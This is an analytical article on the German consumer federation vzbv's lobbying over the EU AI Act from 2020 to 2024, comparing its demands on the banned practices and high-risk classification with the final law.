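# vzbv's lobbying on the EU AI Act, 2021–2024

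## vzbv and its campaign on the AI Act

The Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband (vzbv), in English the Federation of German Consumer Organisations, is the umbrella body of Germany's consumer groups, including the advice centres of the sixteen federal states. It is based in Berlin and gets most of its money from the federal government. From 2020 to 2024 it lobbied EU institutions over the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. vzbv wanted the law to protect people as consumers, because they can lose money to an AI system or a seller's software can shut them out of a market.

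In Germany, private organisations do much of the enforcement of consumer law. vzbv can itself take companies to court, as it described in *AI-Act Verbraucher:innen bei der Umsetzung berücksichtigen* (2024), its paper on implementing the Act in Germany. It also belongs to the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), the Brussels umbrella body of national consumer groups, which took its own positions on the Act.

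### The Act and how the EU made it

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Article 5 bans a short list of practices. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if they meet strict requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Some of these systems are parts of products that EU safety law already covers, and the rest appear in Annex III, a list of uses that includes credit scoring. For a few other kinds of AI, the main duty is to tell people that they are talking to a machine or looking at an artificial image (Article 50, Article 52 in the draft). During the negotiations, lawmakers added separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Nearly all other AI faces no new obligations. The lawyer Benedikt Rohrßen classes the Act as product safety law for AI (Rohrßen (2024), in *KI & CE*). Many of vzbv's objections to the draft stem from this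 approach, because product safety law puts duties on manufacturers, lets them do many of the checks themselves, and does not usually give rights to the people affected by the product.

An EU law like the AI Act starts with a proposal from the European Commission. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, then each work out their own version. The Council uses its version, called the "general approach", as the basis for negotiating with Parliament, according to the Council of the EU's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2022). The three institutions then negotiate a single text in the trilogue, and Parliament and the Council each vote on it.

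The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council adopted its general approach on 6 December 2022, and Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023 after 36 hours of talks, according to AK Europa (2023), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour. Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Gesundheitsindustrie BW's *Gesetz über künstliche Intelligenz* (2024). The Council approved it on 21 May.

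### The submissions of 2020

vzbv began before there was a draft to amend. In February 2020 the Commission had published a White Paper with its first ideas for regulating AI. It wanted binding rules only for applications that passed two tests at once: the application had to belong to a sector on a fixed list, such as healthcare or transport, and it had to pose a high risk in itself. In vzbv's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), comments with the date 11 May 2020 on the cover, the federation objected that insurance and online shopping would fail the first test however much harm an application did there.

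vzbv's main example was Airbnb, which held a patent on software for judging users' trustworthiness from their social media and other online data. A wrong judgement could keep someone off the platform, and vzbv thought that groups systematically excluded by such software might lose millions of euros. This was conjecture about what a company could do, since a patent does not show that Airbnb used the method. vzbv's more general argument is stronger. It pointed out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to a group, as when software charges single parents slightly more, and that the White Paper's definition of risk covered only individuals and companies. It also argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, left a gap because it covers only personal data and does not regulate profiling or scoring as such.

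In September 2020 the Commission was consulting on its "inception impact assessment", a short document that sets out the options before drafting starts. The options ranged from no regulation, through industry codes and a voluntary label, to a binding law covering only certain categories of AI, high-risk applications, or all AI. vzbv's *A European Legal Act laying down Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) favoured a law covering all AI. Every system would have at least light duties, such as transparency, and the duties would increase with the risk.

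vzbv backed this with opinion surveys. In one German poll on discrimination by AI, 55% of respondents preferred stronger regulation as a remedy and 47% mandatory certification, against 7% for voluntary codes of conduct. A BEUC survey found that 64% of consumers in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain strongly agreed that companies use AI to manipulate consumers' decisions. These figures are good evidence of distrust. They say little about how often AI actually harms consumers, and vzbv's further claim, that strict rules would create trust and trust would create demand for European AI, was a forecast.

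### The complaint of 2021

The Commission's April 2021 draft had more risk levels than the White Paper's two, but it did not put duties on every system. Klaus Müller, then vzbv's executive director, called the approach "too weak and not ambitious enough". In vzbv's press statement, he objected that the draft neglected economic damage, for instance from systems that deny people a service based on an opaque personality analysis. He also said the labels gave too little information to help people exercise their rights, and he criticised the Commission for letting most providers (companies that develop AI systems and sell them under their own name) check their own high-risk products.

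vzbv followed with its full case on 5 August 2021 in *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation*, a 28-page position paper. Its central complaint was that the Commission's draft dealt with risks to people "in their capacity as citizens, patients, employees and students" but neglected their economic losses as consumers. Credit scoring was the only classic consumer-market application vzbv found in Annex III. The draft also defined "user" to cover only professional users, which left no term for a person who uses a health app at home or whose application a company's software rejects.

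One of vzbv's examples came from complaints about online payment services. A large provider had been rejecting customers' transfers, allegedly because the stated purpose did not exactly match its specifications, and had then sent in a debt collection agency at the customers' expense. Yet the provider evidently knew whose money it was, since it wrote to them about the rejection. The case illustrates well the kind of harm vzbv meant, which involved modest sums and no threat to health, safety or anyone's job. But vzbv only presumed that an automated process was responsible, and it is also unclear whether that process would have counted as AI under the draft Act.

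vzbv's reasoning also has a weak spot. It discounted the draft's benefits for patients and employees, arguing that EU law already regulated most AI systems in those fields. Someone could say the same of consumer markets, where the EU has had rules against unfair selling for years. vzbv answered this for data protection with its 2020 argument about gaps in the GDPR, but that argument does not cover the rest of consumer law. A narrower but still serious point holds. The Commission could later add uses to Annex III only for risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it could not add a use that caused purely financial harm, however widespread.

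### From amendments to choices

In the 2021 paper, vzbv proposed its own wording for the AI Act while all three institutions could still change their positions. It asked lawmakers to delete one paragraph of the article on updating Annex III, replace "biometric data" with "personal data" in the definition of emotion recognition, and add new areas to the high-risk list.

The Council voted on its position in December 2022, before Parliament did. No vzbv statement from that time has been found. In spring 2023, in a text that the website Mimikama reposted, vzbv criticised the Council's position and wanted ministers to change it on models like ChatGPT, which had become a mass product in the meantime.

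After Parliament's vote of 14 June 2023, Ramona Pop, by then vzbv's executive director, called on the Council and the Commission to accept Parliament's "consumer-friendly proposals". The statement (vzbv, 2023) prioritised individual rights, above all a right to an explanation, along with lawsuits by consumer organisations and risk assessments by independent experts. Pop argued for urgency by citing ChatGPT, which had not existed when vzbv wrote its first papers.

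vzbv's *Recommendations to Improve the AI Act* (2023), dated 7 July, followed three weeks later and was quite different from the 2021 paper. For nearly every disputed article, vzbv recommended whose version the negotiators should adopt, usually Parliament's. It preferred the Commission's original version of the basic rule for what counts as high-risk, because both the Council and Parliament had added exemptions, and it chose the Council's wording on life and health insurance. Its own proposals were mostly small cuts and extensions, such as striking "purposefully" from Parliament's ban on manipulation and giving consumer organisations, as well as public agencies, a say when companies assess a system's effect on fundamental rights.

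This is a sensible way to lobby a trilogue, where negotiators mostly bargain over wordings they already have, though vzbv did not give that as its reason. But it meant that the 2023 recommendations left out vzbv's 2021 demand to ban companies from using emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions, and its demand that outsiders check every high-risk system before sale. vzbv may not have changed its mind, since Pop had called for independent auditing only weeks before.

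### The deal and the final votes

The day after the deal, BEUC called the result "underwhelming" in *EU rules on AI lack punch to sufficiently protect consumers* (2023). It welcomed the ban on social scoring, the right to complain to an authority, the possibility of collective lawsuits, and the high-risk status of AI in insurance. But it objected that the deal left virtual assistants and AI toys basically unregulated and did not require independent audits of the models behind systems like ChatGPT. It was also unhappy that emotion recognition stayed legal, although Article 5 of the final law does ban it at work and in education, except for medical and safety uses.

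That was BEUC's assessment, which vzbv, though a member, did not necessarily share. No vzbv statement on the December deal has been found, nor any vzbv press reaction to Parliament's vote in March 2024 or the Council's in May, though vzbv may have commented.

On 18 April 2024, vzbv published the paper on German implementation. By then it was treating the text of the Act as settled. vzbv announced that it would use its new power to sue over breaches of the Act. It also asked the German legislature to use the leeway that the Act leaves to member states, first of all to ban private companies from identifying people by their faces or other bodily features in places like petrol stations and shopping centres. vzbv had already made this demand in Brussels, without success. It reissued the paper on 12 June, three weeks after the Council's vote.

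### Did vzbv change the law?

Good evidence of vzbv's influence would be an amendment in its own words, a draft that changed after a meeting with its staff, or a negotiator who credited the federation. No such evidence has turned up. That leaves only a comparison of vzbv's demands with the results, which can be badly misleading.

The Commission's draft banned social scoring, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality to their unjustified disadvantage, only for public authorities. In an August 2021 paper, vzbv demanded that the ban cover private companies too. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022) reported that the Council's text of December 2022 did so. The timing is consistent with vzbv having influenced the change, but the EU's data protection authorities had already called for a ban on every kind of social scoring in June 2021. On biometric recognition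 in public places, vzbv openly joined a demand that the European Data Protection Board had already made.

The 2023 recommendations are even weaker evidence of vzbv's influence. Parliament had voted for most of what they contain before vzbv wrote them, so where one of those items appears in the final law, it is most likely there because Parliament's negotiators kept it.

Industry groups pushed in the opposite direction. On the day of the Council's vote, Bitkom (2022), Germany's digital industry association, credited the ministers with improving crucial aspects of the draft but warned that too much attention to risks would slow AI development in Europe. A year later, Bitkom (2023) called the deal a regulatory ball and chain for companies. The German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) was milder at first. Its *EU AI Act* (2023) welcomed the agreement as a step towards legal certainty, but its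 *Plenary Vote of the EU Parliament on the AI Act* (2024) warned that the Act could become a drag on German AI firms. This pressure may explain why vzbv's unsuccessful demands failed, but that is as hard to prove as vzbv's own influence where its demands succeeded.

If vzbv influenced any government, it was most likely Germany's. Germany attached a three-sentence statement to the Council's vote of December 2022, given in full in the Council of the EU's *Erklärung Deutschlands* (2022). In it, Germany supported the text, saw room for improvement in some aspects, and referred to its written comments of 8 November. It did not name any demand made by vzbv or anyone else. Austria, by contrast, used its own statement, on the website konsumentenfragen.at, to ask for a ban in principle on emotion recognition, with exceptions only under strict safeguards. This comes close to what vzbv had wanted in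 2021.

The German comments are known only from secondhand accounts. Euractiv's *Tech Brief* (2023) placed the German government much closer to Parliament than to the Council on emotion recognition and on the classification of high-risk systems. According to *In Brussels, governments and parliament discuss a law on artificial intelligence* (2023), the government also wanted EU law to ban AI scoring of debtors and of claims to social housing. vzbv had raised debt collection and access to housing in 2021, but it had asked for high-risk status in those areas, not a ban.

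Germany's trade unions had firmer evidence of influence. The union confederation DGB (2023) quoted a passage from the November comments that supported letting member states make their own rules on AI at work, as the DGB had proposed. vzbv has no comparable passage to cite. Even for the DGB, the match does not prove that its proposal influenced the comments, and the Council had not adopted the idea.

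Germany's later positions partly matched vzbv's. In August 2023 the government told members of parliament that it was arguing for rights for affected people, a departure from ordinary product regulation that closely matched vzbv's position. In the same answer, which appears in the Bundestag's *Die Positionen der Bundesregierung in der weiteren Verhandlung zur KI-Verordnung* (2023), it saw no reason to depart from the usual system of product checks, which vzbv wanted to replace with independent audits. Germany's last push in the negotiations, in January 2024, went against vzbv. Agence Europe's *Germany announces support for agreement on AI Act* reported that Germany was holding out against the finished deal because the Free Democrats, the coalition's pro-business party, wanted lighter requirements. When the party gave way, its digital minister Volker Wissing told Bloomberg that he had "campaigned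 until the very end for more innovation-friendly rules".

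## Which uses of AI vzbv wanted banned

The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained four bans. Two covered AI that manipulates people or exploits their weaknesses, one covered social scoring by public authorities, and one covered police use of live facial recognition and similar techniques in public places. In its position paper of August 2021, vzbv called all four too narrow and asked for a fifth, on companies using AI to read their customers' emotions.

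Article 5 of the 2024 law contains eight bans. They have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a web page of Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. A company that breaks one can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly because the fines are so high. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what Article 5 means, but regulators will probably start from them.

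### Manipulation and exploited weaknesses

Article 5(1)(a) of the draft banned a manipulative AI system only if it used "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness", did so "in order to" distort someone's behaviour, and the distortion caused or was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. Article 5(1)(b), on exploiting weaknesses, had the same conditions on intent and harm, and it protected only people whose weakness came from their age or from a physical or mental disability.

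vzbv wanted a general ban on AI that uses "dark patterns", meaning designs that steer people into choices they would not freely make. It pointed to Amazon, which according to Norway's Consumer Council made it confusing to cancel a Prime subscription, and to video games, where German players spent almost €1.8 billion on in-game purchases in 2018. In one survey, a fifth of the players who bought such items had not realised that they would gain no advantage. This is decent evidence that dark patterns cost people money, but none of it is about AI. vzbv's point was that AI could tailor the same tricks to each person.

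vzbv cited the Canadian car insurer Kanetix, which was already using AI software to find and target undecided customers and had raised its sales rate by 13%. The increase shows that the targeting worked, but not that anyone bought a bad policy. vzbv also conceded that a human salesperson can look for customers' weaknesses, but argued that software can do so with far more data, in real time, and on many customers at once.

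The word "subliminal" was the easiest of the draft's conditions to attack because, as vzbv explained in its 2023 recommendations, it left people unprotected from manipulation they can just about notice. vzbv wanted to delete it and refer only to "manipulative or deceptive techniques". It got the substance of what it wanted. The final text, which the Council of the European Union published before signature, keeps the word but makes subliminal techniques one of several alternatives, next to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The Commission's guidelines also cover influence people are aware of but cannot resist.

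The draft banned techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. In 2021 vzbv objected that intent was "near to impossible to prove", since companies will hardly admit that they meant harm. It gave the example of stalking software sold as a tool for parents to track their children. The Council and Parliament both responded by adding "or the effect of", and the final law covers techniques with either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour. But Parliament also added "purposefully" to its version. vzbv thought this brought back the intent requirement and asked the negotiators to delete it, without success.

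The Commission has since interpreted "purposefully" in a way that removes most of vzbv's worry. It considers a technique purposefully manipulative if someone designed it to undermine free choice or if it "objectively" aims to, even if nobody intended harm. The ban can even cover a system that picked up manipulative behaviour from its training data against its maker's wishes. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the maker took suitable precautions. The Commission also treats deceptive techniques as a separate category, to which "purposefully" does not apply. vzbv was still right to want the word removed, because a court could give it its ordinary meaning.

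The Act also kept the condition, which vzbv opposed in 2023, that the manipulation must cause people "to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". vzbv argued that this is impossible to prove because it requires showing what someone would have done without the manipulation. That objection goes too far, because the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 defines the distortion of consumers' behaviour in almost the same words, and courts have worked with that definition for years. The Commission asks only for a plausible causal link, though even that is hard for consumers to show when they cannot see how the software works.

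vzbv wanted the law to count financial loss, discrimination and deception as harm, as well as physical and psychological damage. Parliament deleted the words "physical or psychological", which vzbv supported, and the final law also leaves them out, requiring "significant harm" instead. That threshold predates the last round of talks. A version of the article in Taylor Wessing's *AI Act* (2023), a law firm's overview from that spring, already included both "significant harm" and the test of whether someone takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken. vzbv's July recommendations criticised the test but did not mention the word "significant".

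This looks like an oversight, because vzbv had seen the problem two years earlier. Its 2021 paper quoted the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who warned that harm can build up "without a single event tripping a threshold of seriousness". If a game manipulates a million players into spending €5 each, no single player has suffered significant harm, but a consumer organisation could argue that the players as a group have, since the article also protects a "group of persons", as vzbv had wanted. This argument is untested, though Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, gives it a little support by mentioning financial interests and harms that accumulate over time.

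vzbv's last objection concerned the list of vulnerable groups. Anyone can be vulnerable for a while, it argued in 2021, through grief, exhaustion, pain or medication, and a seller's software could exploit that moment. It wanted the ban to protect all consumers. By 2023 it had settled for a longer list, which it credited to the Council and Parliament and which added personality traits and a person's social or economic situation. The final Article 5(1)(b) covers age, disability and "a specific social or economic situation". Personality traits are not on the list, and neither are grief and exhaustion.

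A widow whom an AI system pressures into an expensive contract may therefore have to rely on the ban on manipulation, which the Commission interprets as covering techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or a person's situation. That case is harder to make because the ban on manipulation includes the word "purposefully" and a test of whether the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, neither of which appears in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities.

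Article 5 will probably not cover most of what vzbv called dark patterns. Under recital 29, common and lawful practices in fields such as advertising do not in themselves count as harmful manipulation. Targeting undecided insurance customers would almost certainly be allowed under Article 5. The existing law on unfair selling, which the recital leaves in force, applies to a confusing cancellation page whether or not AI designed it.

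### Social scoring

The draft banned public authorities from using AI to rate people's trustworthiness based on their behaviour or personality if the rating led to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that was unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

vzbv had no quarrel with these limits, which it thought captured the cases where scoring goes wrong. It wanted the same ban to apply to companies, because a private score can exclude people from whole markets. It also accepted that scoring for a narrow purpose can be useful. Credit scoring was its example, under strict rules such as transparency for consumers and scrutiny by independent experts. It considered both lacking at Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau.

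The Council and Parliament both extended the ban on social scoring to private companies, and in 2023 vzbv asked the negotiators to keep that extension. The final Article 5(1)(c) applies to everyone. It also no longer mentions trustworthiness, so it can cover other scores, such as one for a customer's likely profitability.

vzbv's standard example was again Airbnb's patent for judging guests by their online data. According to a press report that vzbv cited, the software looks for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The patent itself breaks no rule, because Article 5 covers only marketing an AI system, putting it into service or using it. Suppose, though, that Airbnb did use the software to turn guests away.

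Most of the conditions in the European Commission's guidelines would be easy to meet. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and it can rest on known facts or on traits that software infers. The evaluation must draw on data from "a certain period of time", which rules out a one-off rating from one specific context but not a review of years of posts. Turning a guest away is unfavourable treatment, even if the guest suffers no measurable loss. Having an employee make the final decision would not help Airbnb, as long as the score played a sufficiently important part in it.

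The difficult question is whether Airbnb's use of guests' social media posts meets either of the two conditions that vzbv wanted to keep, since one is enough for the ban to apply. The settings look unrelated, because posts that people wrote for their friends have little to do with renting a holiday flat. Airbnb could reply that it was protecting hosts from damage and crime. Recital 31 exempts lawful evaluations for a specific purpose, but the Commission takes this to mean mainly cases where legislation specifies which data are relevant, and it is hard to imagine a law that names a guest's social media posts.

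The final text therefore probably bans what vzbv feared. It probably does not ban a score that Airbnb bases only on a guest's conduct during earlier stays, such as leaving bills unpaid or breaking furniture, because those data come from the same setting in which the score is used and refusing the guest may be a proportionate response.

The rules on credit scoring are close to what vzbv wanted. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Schufa's score is a form of profiling under data protection law. The Commission takes this to mean that such a score may also be an "evaluation" under Article 5 of the AI Act, which is illegal only if the article's other conditions are met. A lender that scores applicants on whether they repay their debts is unlikely to break the ban, but one that scores them on their holiday photos might.

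### Biometric identification

Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces or the way they walk, either live or from recordings. The Commission proposed to ban it only when the police use it live in public places.

In 2021 vzbv asked for the ban to cover companies too, and recordings as well as live images, since the damage to privacy is often the same. Its examples were smart glasses and phone apps that identify passengers on a train, which it called theoretical, and shopping centres that analyse their camera footage. vzbv acknowledged that data protection law already covered such uses, but considered the risk large enough to justify an outright ban. In the same paper, it asked for a ban on companies using AI to analyse the sweat, breath and dust that people leave behind, unless this clearly benefits the consumer. That idea does not appear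 in the 2023 recommendations or in the final Article 5.

By 2023 Parliament had voted to ban all live identification in public places, whether by police or companies, and vzbv backed this. vzbv also welcomed what it called an "exemption" that would let police identify people from recordings in cases of serious crime, with a judge's prior approval. The word "exemption" implies that all other identification from recordings would be illegal, including by companies, but vzbv no longer demanded this explicitly. By welcoming the exemption, vzbv also accepted police use of identification for the first time.

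The final Article 5(1)(h) is much closer to the Commission's draft. It bans live identification in publicly accessible places "for the purposes of law enforcement" and then allows it for three aims:

- finding missing people and the victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
- preventing an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

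A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand, but in an emergency the police must request approval within 24 hours. The member state must also have already passed a law allowing such uses.

A shopping centre counts as a publicly accessible place under the Act, although it is private property. But the ban covers only law enforcement, so it does not apply to the centre's owner unless the owner acts on behalf of the police. The owner still has to comply with the GDPR, which prohibits processing biometric data, with limited exceptions. According to recital 39, national data protection authorities have already used that rule to prohibit remote identification for purposes other than law enforcement. The gap that vzbv complained about is therefore smaller than Article 5 alone suggests, but there is still no flat ban that applies regardless of how an authority reads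 the GDPR's exceptions.

In April 2024, vzbv asked Germany for such a ban, covering recordings as well as live images. It told lawmakers to examine whether they could impose it under Article 9(4) of the GDPR, which lets member states add "conditions, including limitations" to the rules on biometric data. In June, vzbv repeated the request and the legal argument word for word.

vzbv was wise to ask for an examination, because it is debatable whether a complete ban is still a "limitation". The AI Act offers a second possible basis. Under Article 5(5), member states may pass "more restrictive laws" on remote biometric identification. But the sentence comes at the end of a paragraph about the police, and a company fighting a German ban would surely point that out.

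### Scraped faces and the other added bans

Parliament also proposed bans missing from the 2021 draft, and vzbv supported two of them in 2023. One prohibited building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or surveillance cameras. vzbv named PimEyes, a search engine that lets anyone upload a photo of a stranger and find other pictures of that person, and worried especially about women with stalkers. Article 5(1)(e) of the final Act contains the ban. It covers only images of faces, although vzbv had pointed out that software can also recognise people in camera footage by height, posture and gait.

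The other ban concerns software that sorts people by their bodily features. vzbv backed Parliament's wording, which covered sensitive or protected attributes in general, apart from approved therapeutic uses. The final Article 5(1)(g) covers only race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life and sexual orientation. The ban therefore does not cover a shop display that guesses a customer's age or sex.

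vzbv demanded nothing equivalent to Article 5(1)(d), which bans predicting that someone will commit a crime based purely on their profile or personality. It also demanded nothing equivalent to the bans the EU added in July 2026 on AI systems that produce intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material, as described in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a page by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS.

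### Emotion recognition

The 2021 draft treated emotion-detection software as high-risk only in areas such as policing. Elsewhere, companies only had to tell people they were using it. vzbv wanted to ban companies from analysing consumers' emotions, with exceptions for clearly defined purposes such as medicine and research.

vzbv's reason was that reading people's emotions gives businesses more bargaining power over them. For example, a car dealer who can detect a customer's stress or eagerness knows better how far to push the price. vzbv cited ShelfPoint, a system for shop shelves that watches shoppers' faces and estimates their mood, age, sex and ethnic background to increase sales. It also gave the hypothetical example of landlords using AI lie detectors on prospective tenants.

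The lie detector example was based on the insurance start-up Lemonade, which had customers submit their claims on video and, according to vzbv, had developed software to look for signs of fraud in their faces. After criticism, the company said that it used facial recognition only to catch people who file several claims. vzbv presented this as a warning, but on the same page it listed fraud detection among the useful applications that the law should continue to allow. An insurer's lie detector is a form of fraud detection, and the insurer would say that it benefits honest customers by lowering their premiums.

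vzbv did require a "clear and proven benefit of the consumer", which Lemonade might have failed to show, but as drafted the exception could have swallowed one of its own best examples. By 2023 vzbv was warning, in its comments on credit scoring, that some fraud detection systems had proved error-prone and discriminatory.

In its 2023 recommendations, vzbv asked for emotion recognition to be classified as high-risk rather than banned. By then, neither Parliament nor the Council was proposing the ban it had wanted. Parliament had voted to ban emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education, but not in shops or customer service. The final Article 5(1)(f) bans it only in workplaces and education. Recital 44 justifies this by citing doubts about whether the technology works and the "imbalance of power" between employers and workers or schools and students. vzbv had made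 the same argument about companies and customers in 2021, but lawmakers did not extend the ban to cover them.

In its 2024 papers, vzbv gave the example of customer hotlines that analyse callers' emotions in real time. Such software could tell the agent that a caller sounds anxious and may accept a worse offer. A call centre is a workplace, but the caller does not work there, and recital 44 is clearly about people in a weak position towards their employer. On the most natural reading, the company may therefore analyse the caller but not the agent. If the software also rates how cheerful the agent sounds, that part is illegal unless it serves a medical or safety purpose. Analysing the caller is high-risk under Annex III, and the company has to disclose it. If the agent uses the caller's anxiety to sell something ruinous, the ban on manipulation might apply, provided all its conditions are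 met.

The draft's rules on emotion recognition applied only to software that met its definition of an "emotion recognition system". That definition covered only systems that work with biometric data, and it used the GDPR's meaning of that term, which requires that the data can uniquely identify someone. vzbv noticed that this left a loophole, since a hotline could measure the pitch, rhythm and speed of a voice without keeping anything that identifies the speaker, and a website could infer moods from typing and cursor movements. vzbv therefore wanted the definition to refer to "personal data" instead.

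The final definition of emotion recognition (Article 3(39), numbered 3(34) in the draft) still uses the term "biometric data", but lawmakers changed its meaning. Under the new Article 3(34), biometric data are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and they no longer have to identify the person uniquely. The pitch and speed of a caller's voice fit this definition, at least when the company knows which customer is calling. Typing rhythm probably does too.

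vzbv's wording would still have covered more. If the customer writes to the company's chat service instead of phoning, software that finds anger in the words alone is using personal data, but hardly biometric data. Neither version clearly covers another of vzbv's examples, a shop that analyses the mood of customers it cannot identify, because data about a person whom nobody can identify are not personal data at all.

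## Which AI systems count as high-risk, and who checks them

The dispute over most of the software that worried vzbv, such as programs that price insurance or rank applicants for a flat, was about whether it would count as high-risk and so have to meet the Act's strict requirements. Nobody proposed banning this software.

Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside safety check under older EU law, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk if its intended use appears in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. The provider's stated purpose is decisive, so ranking software can be high-risk when a company sells it for sorting job applicants but free of duties when it is sold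 for sorting restaurants.

The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works, build in automatic logging and design the system so that a person can oversee it. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose. Before it is sold, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets all these requirements. The provider then attaches the CE mark, which is also used on toys and phone chargers.

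### Economic harm and the six areas

In 2021 vzbv complained that the draft neglected financial harm and consumer rights, but it did not want every system that posed these risks to be classed as high-risk. It suggested a medium-risk category for less dangerous systems, with duties that went beyond labelling, but did not define them.

vzbv named six areas that belonged in Annex III. The final list contains parts of some of them:

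| Area vzbv named in 2021 | Final Annex III |
|---|---|
| Insurance, including pricing, risk classes and claims | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Automated investment for consumers | No entry |
| Payment services and debt collection | No entry |
| Scoring and profiling that determine access to services or markets | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except fraud detection |
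| Access to housing, including scores for tenants and buyers | No entry of its own |
| Access to social security, including reimbursements | Public benefits and services, where a public authority or someone acting for it uses the system |

vzbv's evidence for these areas was uneven. It was best on insurance, where companies were already watching how customers drive or exercise and adjusting premiums or bonuses to match. vzbv feared that insurers would use bonus schemes to price some groups out of the market. It could quote an insurer on this, from a report by a German government advisory council, who warned that such tariffs might come at the expense of people whose illnesses have nothing to do with lifestyle. On automated investment, by contrast, vzbv called the danger obvious and cited only an online definition of a robo-adviser. EU investment law already requires firms that manage a client's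 money to check that the investments suit the client.

The request on social security was partly redundant because the Commission's draft already listed systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. vzbv's summary of its paper left this area out.

vzbv also wanted the list to stay open. Under Article 7 of the draft, the Commission could add new uses later, but only inside the eight existing areas. vzbv asked lawmakers to delete that limit and to let the Commission consider consumer rights and economic harm when it updated the list. The final Article 7 contains neither change. The Commission could perhaps add car insurance, as an essential private service, but it could not create an area for video games.

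There is a good legal reason for the limit. The EU treaties let lawmakers delegate only "non-essential" changes to the Commission, and an unrestricted power to extend the Act to new parts of the economy would be hard to describe as non-essential. Adding new areas therefore requires a new law. The Commission must report on whether new areas are needed by 2 August 2028, and every four years after that.

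The rule on economic harm may be less strict than vzbv feared. Recital 48 lists consumer protection among the fundamental rights relevant to classification, which gives the Commission an argument for adding a use that mainly costs people money to the high-risk list. The argument is not strong, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights treats consumer protection as a policy goal and gives individuals no direct claim to it.

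### The dispute over Article 6

Under the Commission's original rule, any system with a use on the Annex III list automatically counted as high-risk. In 2022 the Council exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision. Parliament wanted a listed system to count only if it posed a significant risk, and wanted to let providers judge that themselves.

vzbv asked the negotiators in July 2023 to return to the Commission's rule. It argued that providers have an "overwhelming incentive" to play down risks and that self-assessment would turn the Act into a "toothless tiger". It also expected the vaguer rule to cause lawsuits, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. And it saw no need for a second test, since the uses in Annex III were already narrow and their potential for harm was evident.

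The point about incentives is sound, but vzbv left out Parliament's safeguard. A provider that considered its system harmless had to notify the national authority, which then had three months to object. If the provider sold a misclassified system before the three months were up, it faced a fine.

The uses on the list are also broader than vzbv suggested. For example, Annex III covers AI for recruitment, which could include a tool that only converts CVs to the same layout. Under the automatic rule, the maker of that tool could face the same documentation, logging and risk management requirements as the maker of software that rejects candidates. A filter spares the toolmaker that expense. It probably also makes a long list easier for governments to accept, because they need not worry about every trivial tool in each area.

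Under the final Article 6(3), a listed system escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. At least one of four conditions must also apply. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
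- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating the files

Providers still apply this test to their own products. They must write down their reasons before the sale, show them to the authorities on request and register the system in a public EU database. They do not need prior approval. The final law has tighter criteria than Parliament's version but a weaker check. An authority that disagrees can still order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

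A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and this exception to the filter addresses much of vzbv's objection. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR. Profiling means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, for instance to predict their reliability, behaviour or finances. Nearly every score a company gives a consumer fits this definition.

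### A score for tenants

Annex III has no entry for housing, so software that a letting agency buys to score applicants for a flat is high-risk only if it falls under another entry.

A score that estimates whether an applicant will pay the rent probably counts as high-risk. Annex III lists systems that "evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons", and it does not limit this to loans. According to Recital 58, credit scores matter partly because they determine access to essential services such as housing. The provider could not then avoid this classification by arguing that the score merely prepares the letting agent's decision, because the software profiles the applicants.

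If the software instead predicts who will be noisy, complain about repairs or move out within a year, it is still profiling applicants, but it is not assessing their creditworthiness. The profiling rule applies only to systems already listed in Annex III, so a landlord could reject applicants on such a score without the software counting as high-risk. The wording vzbv proposed in 2021 would have closed this gap. Software used by a city's housing office may still count as high-risk, since Annex III covers public benefits and recital 58 includes housing assistance among them.

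The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could settle how broadly the term "creditworthiness" applies. A draft was open for public consultation until 23 July 2026.

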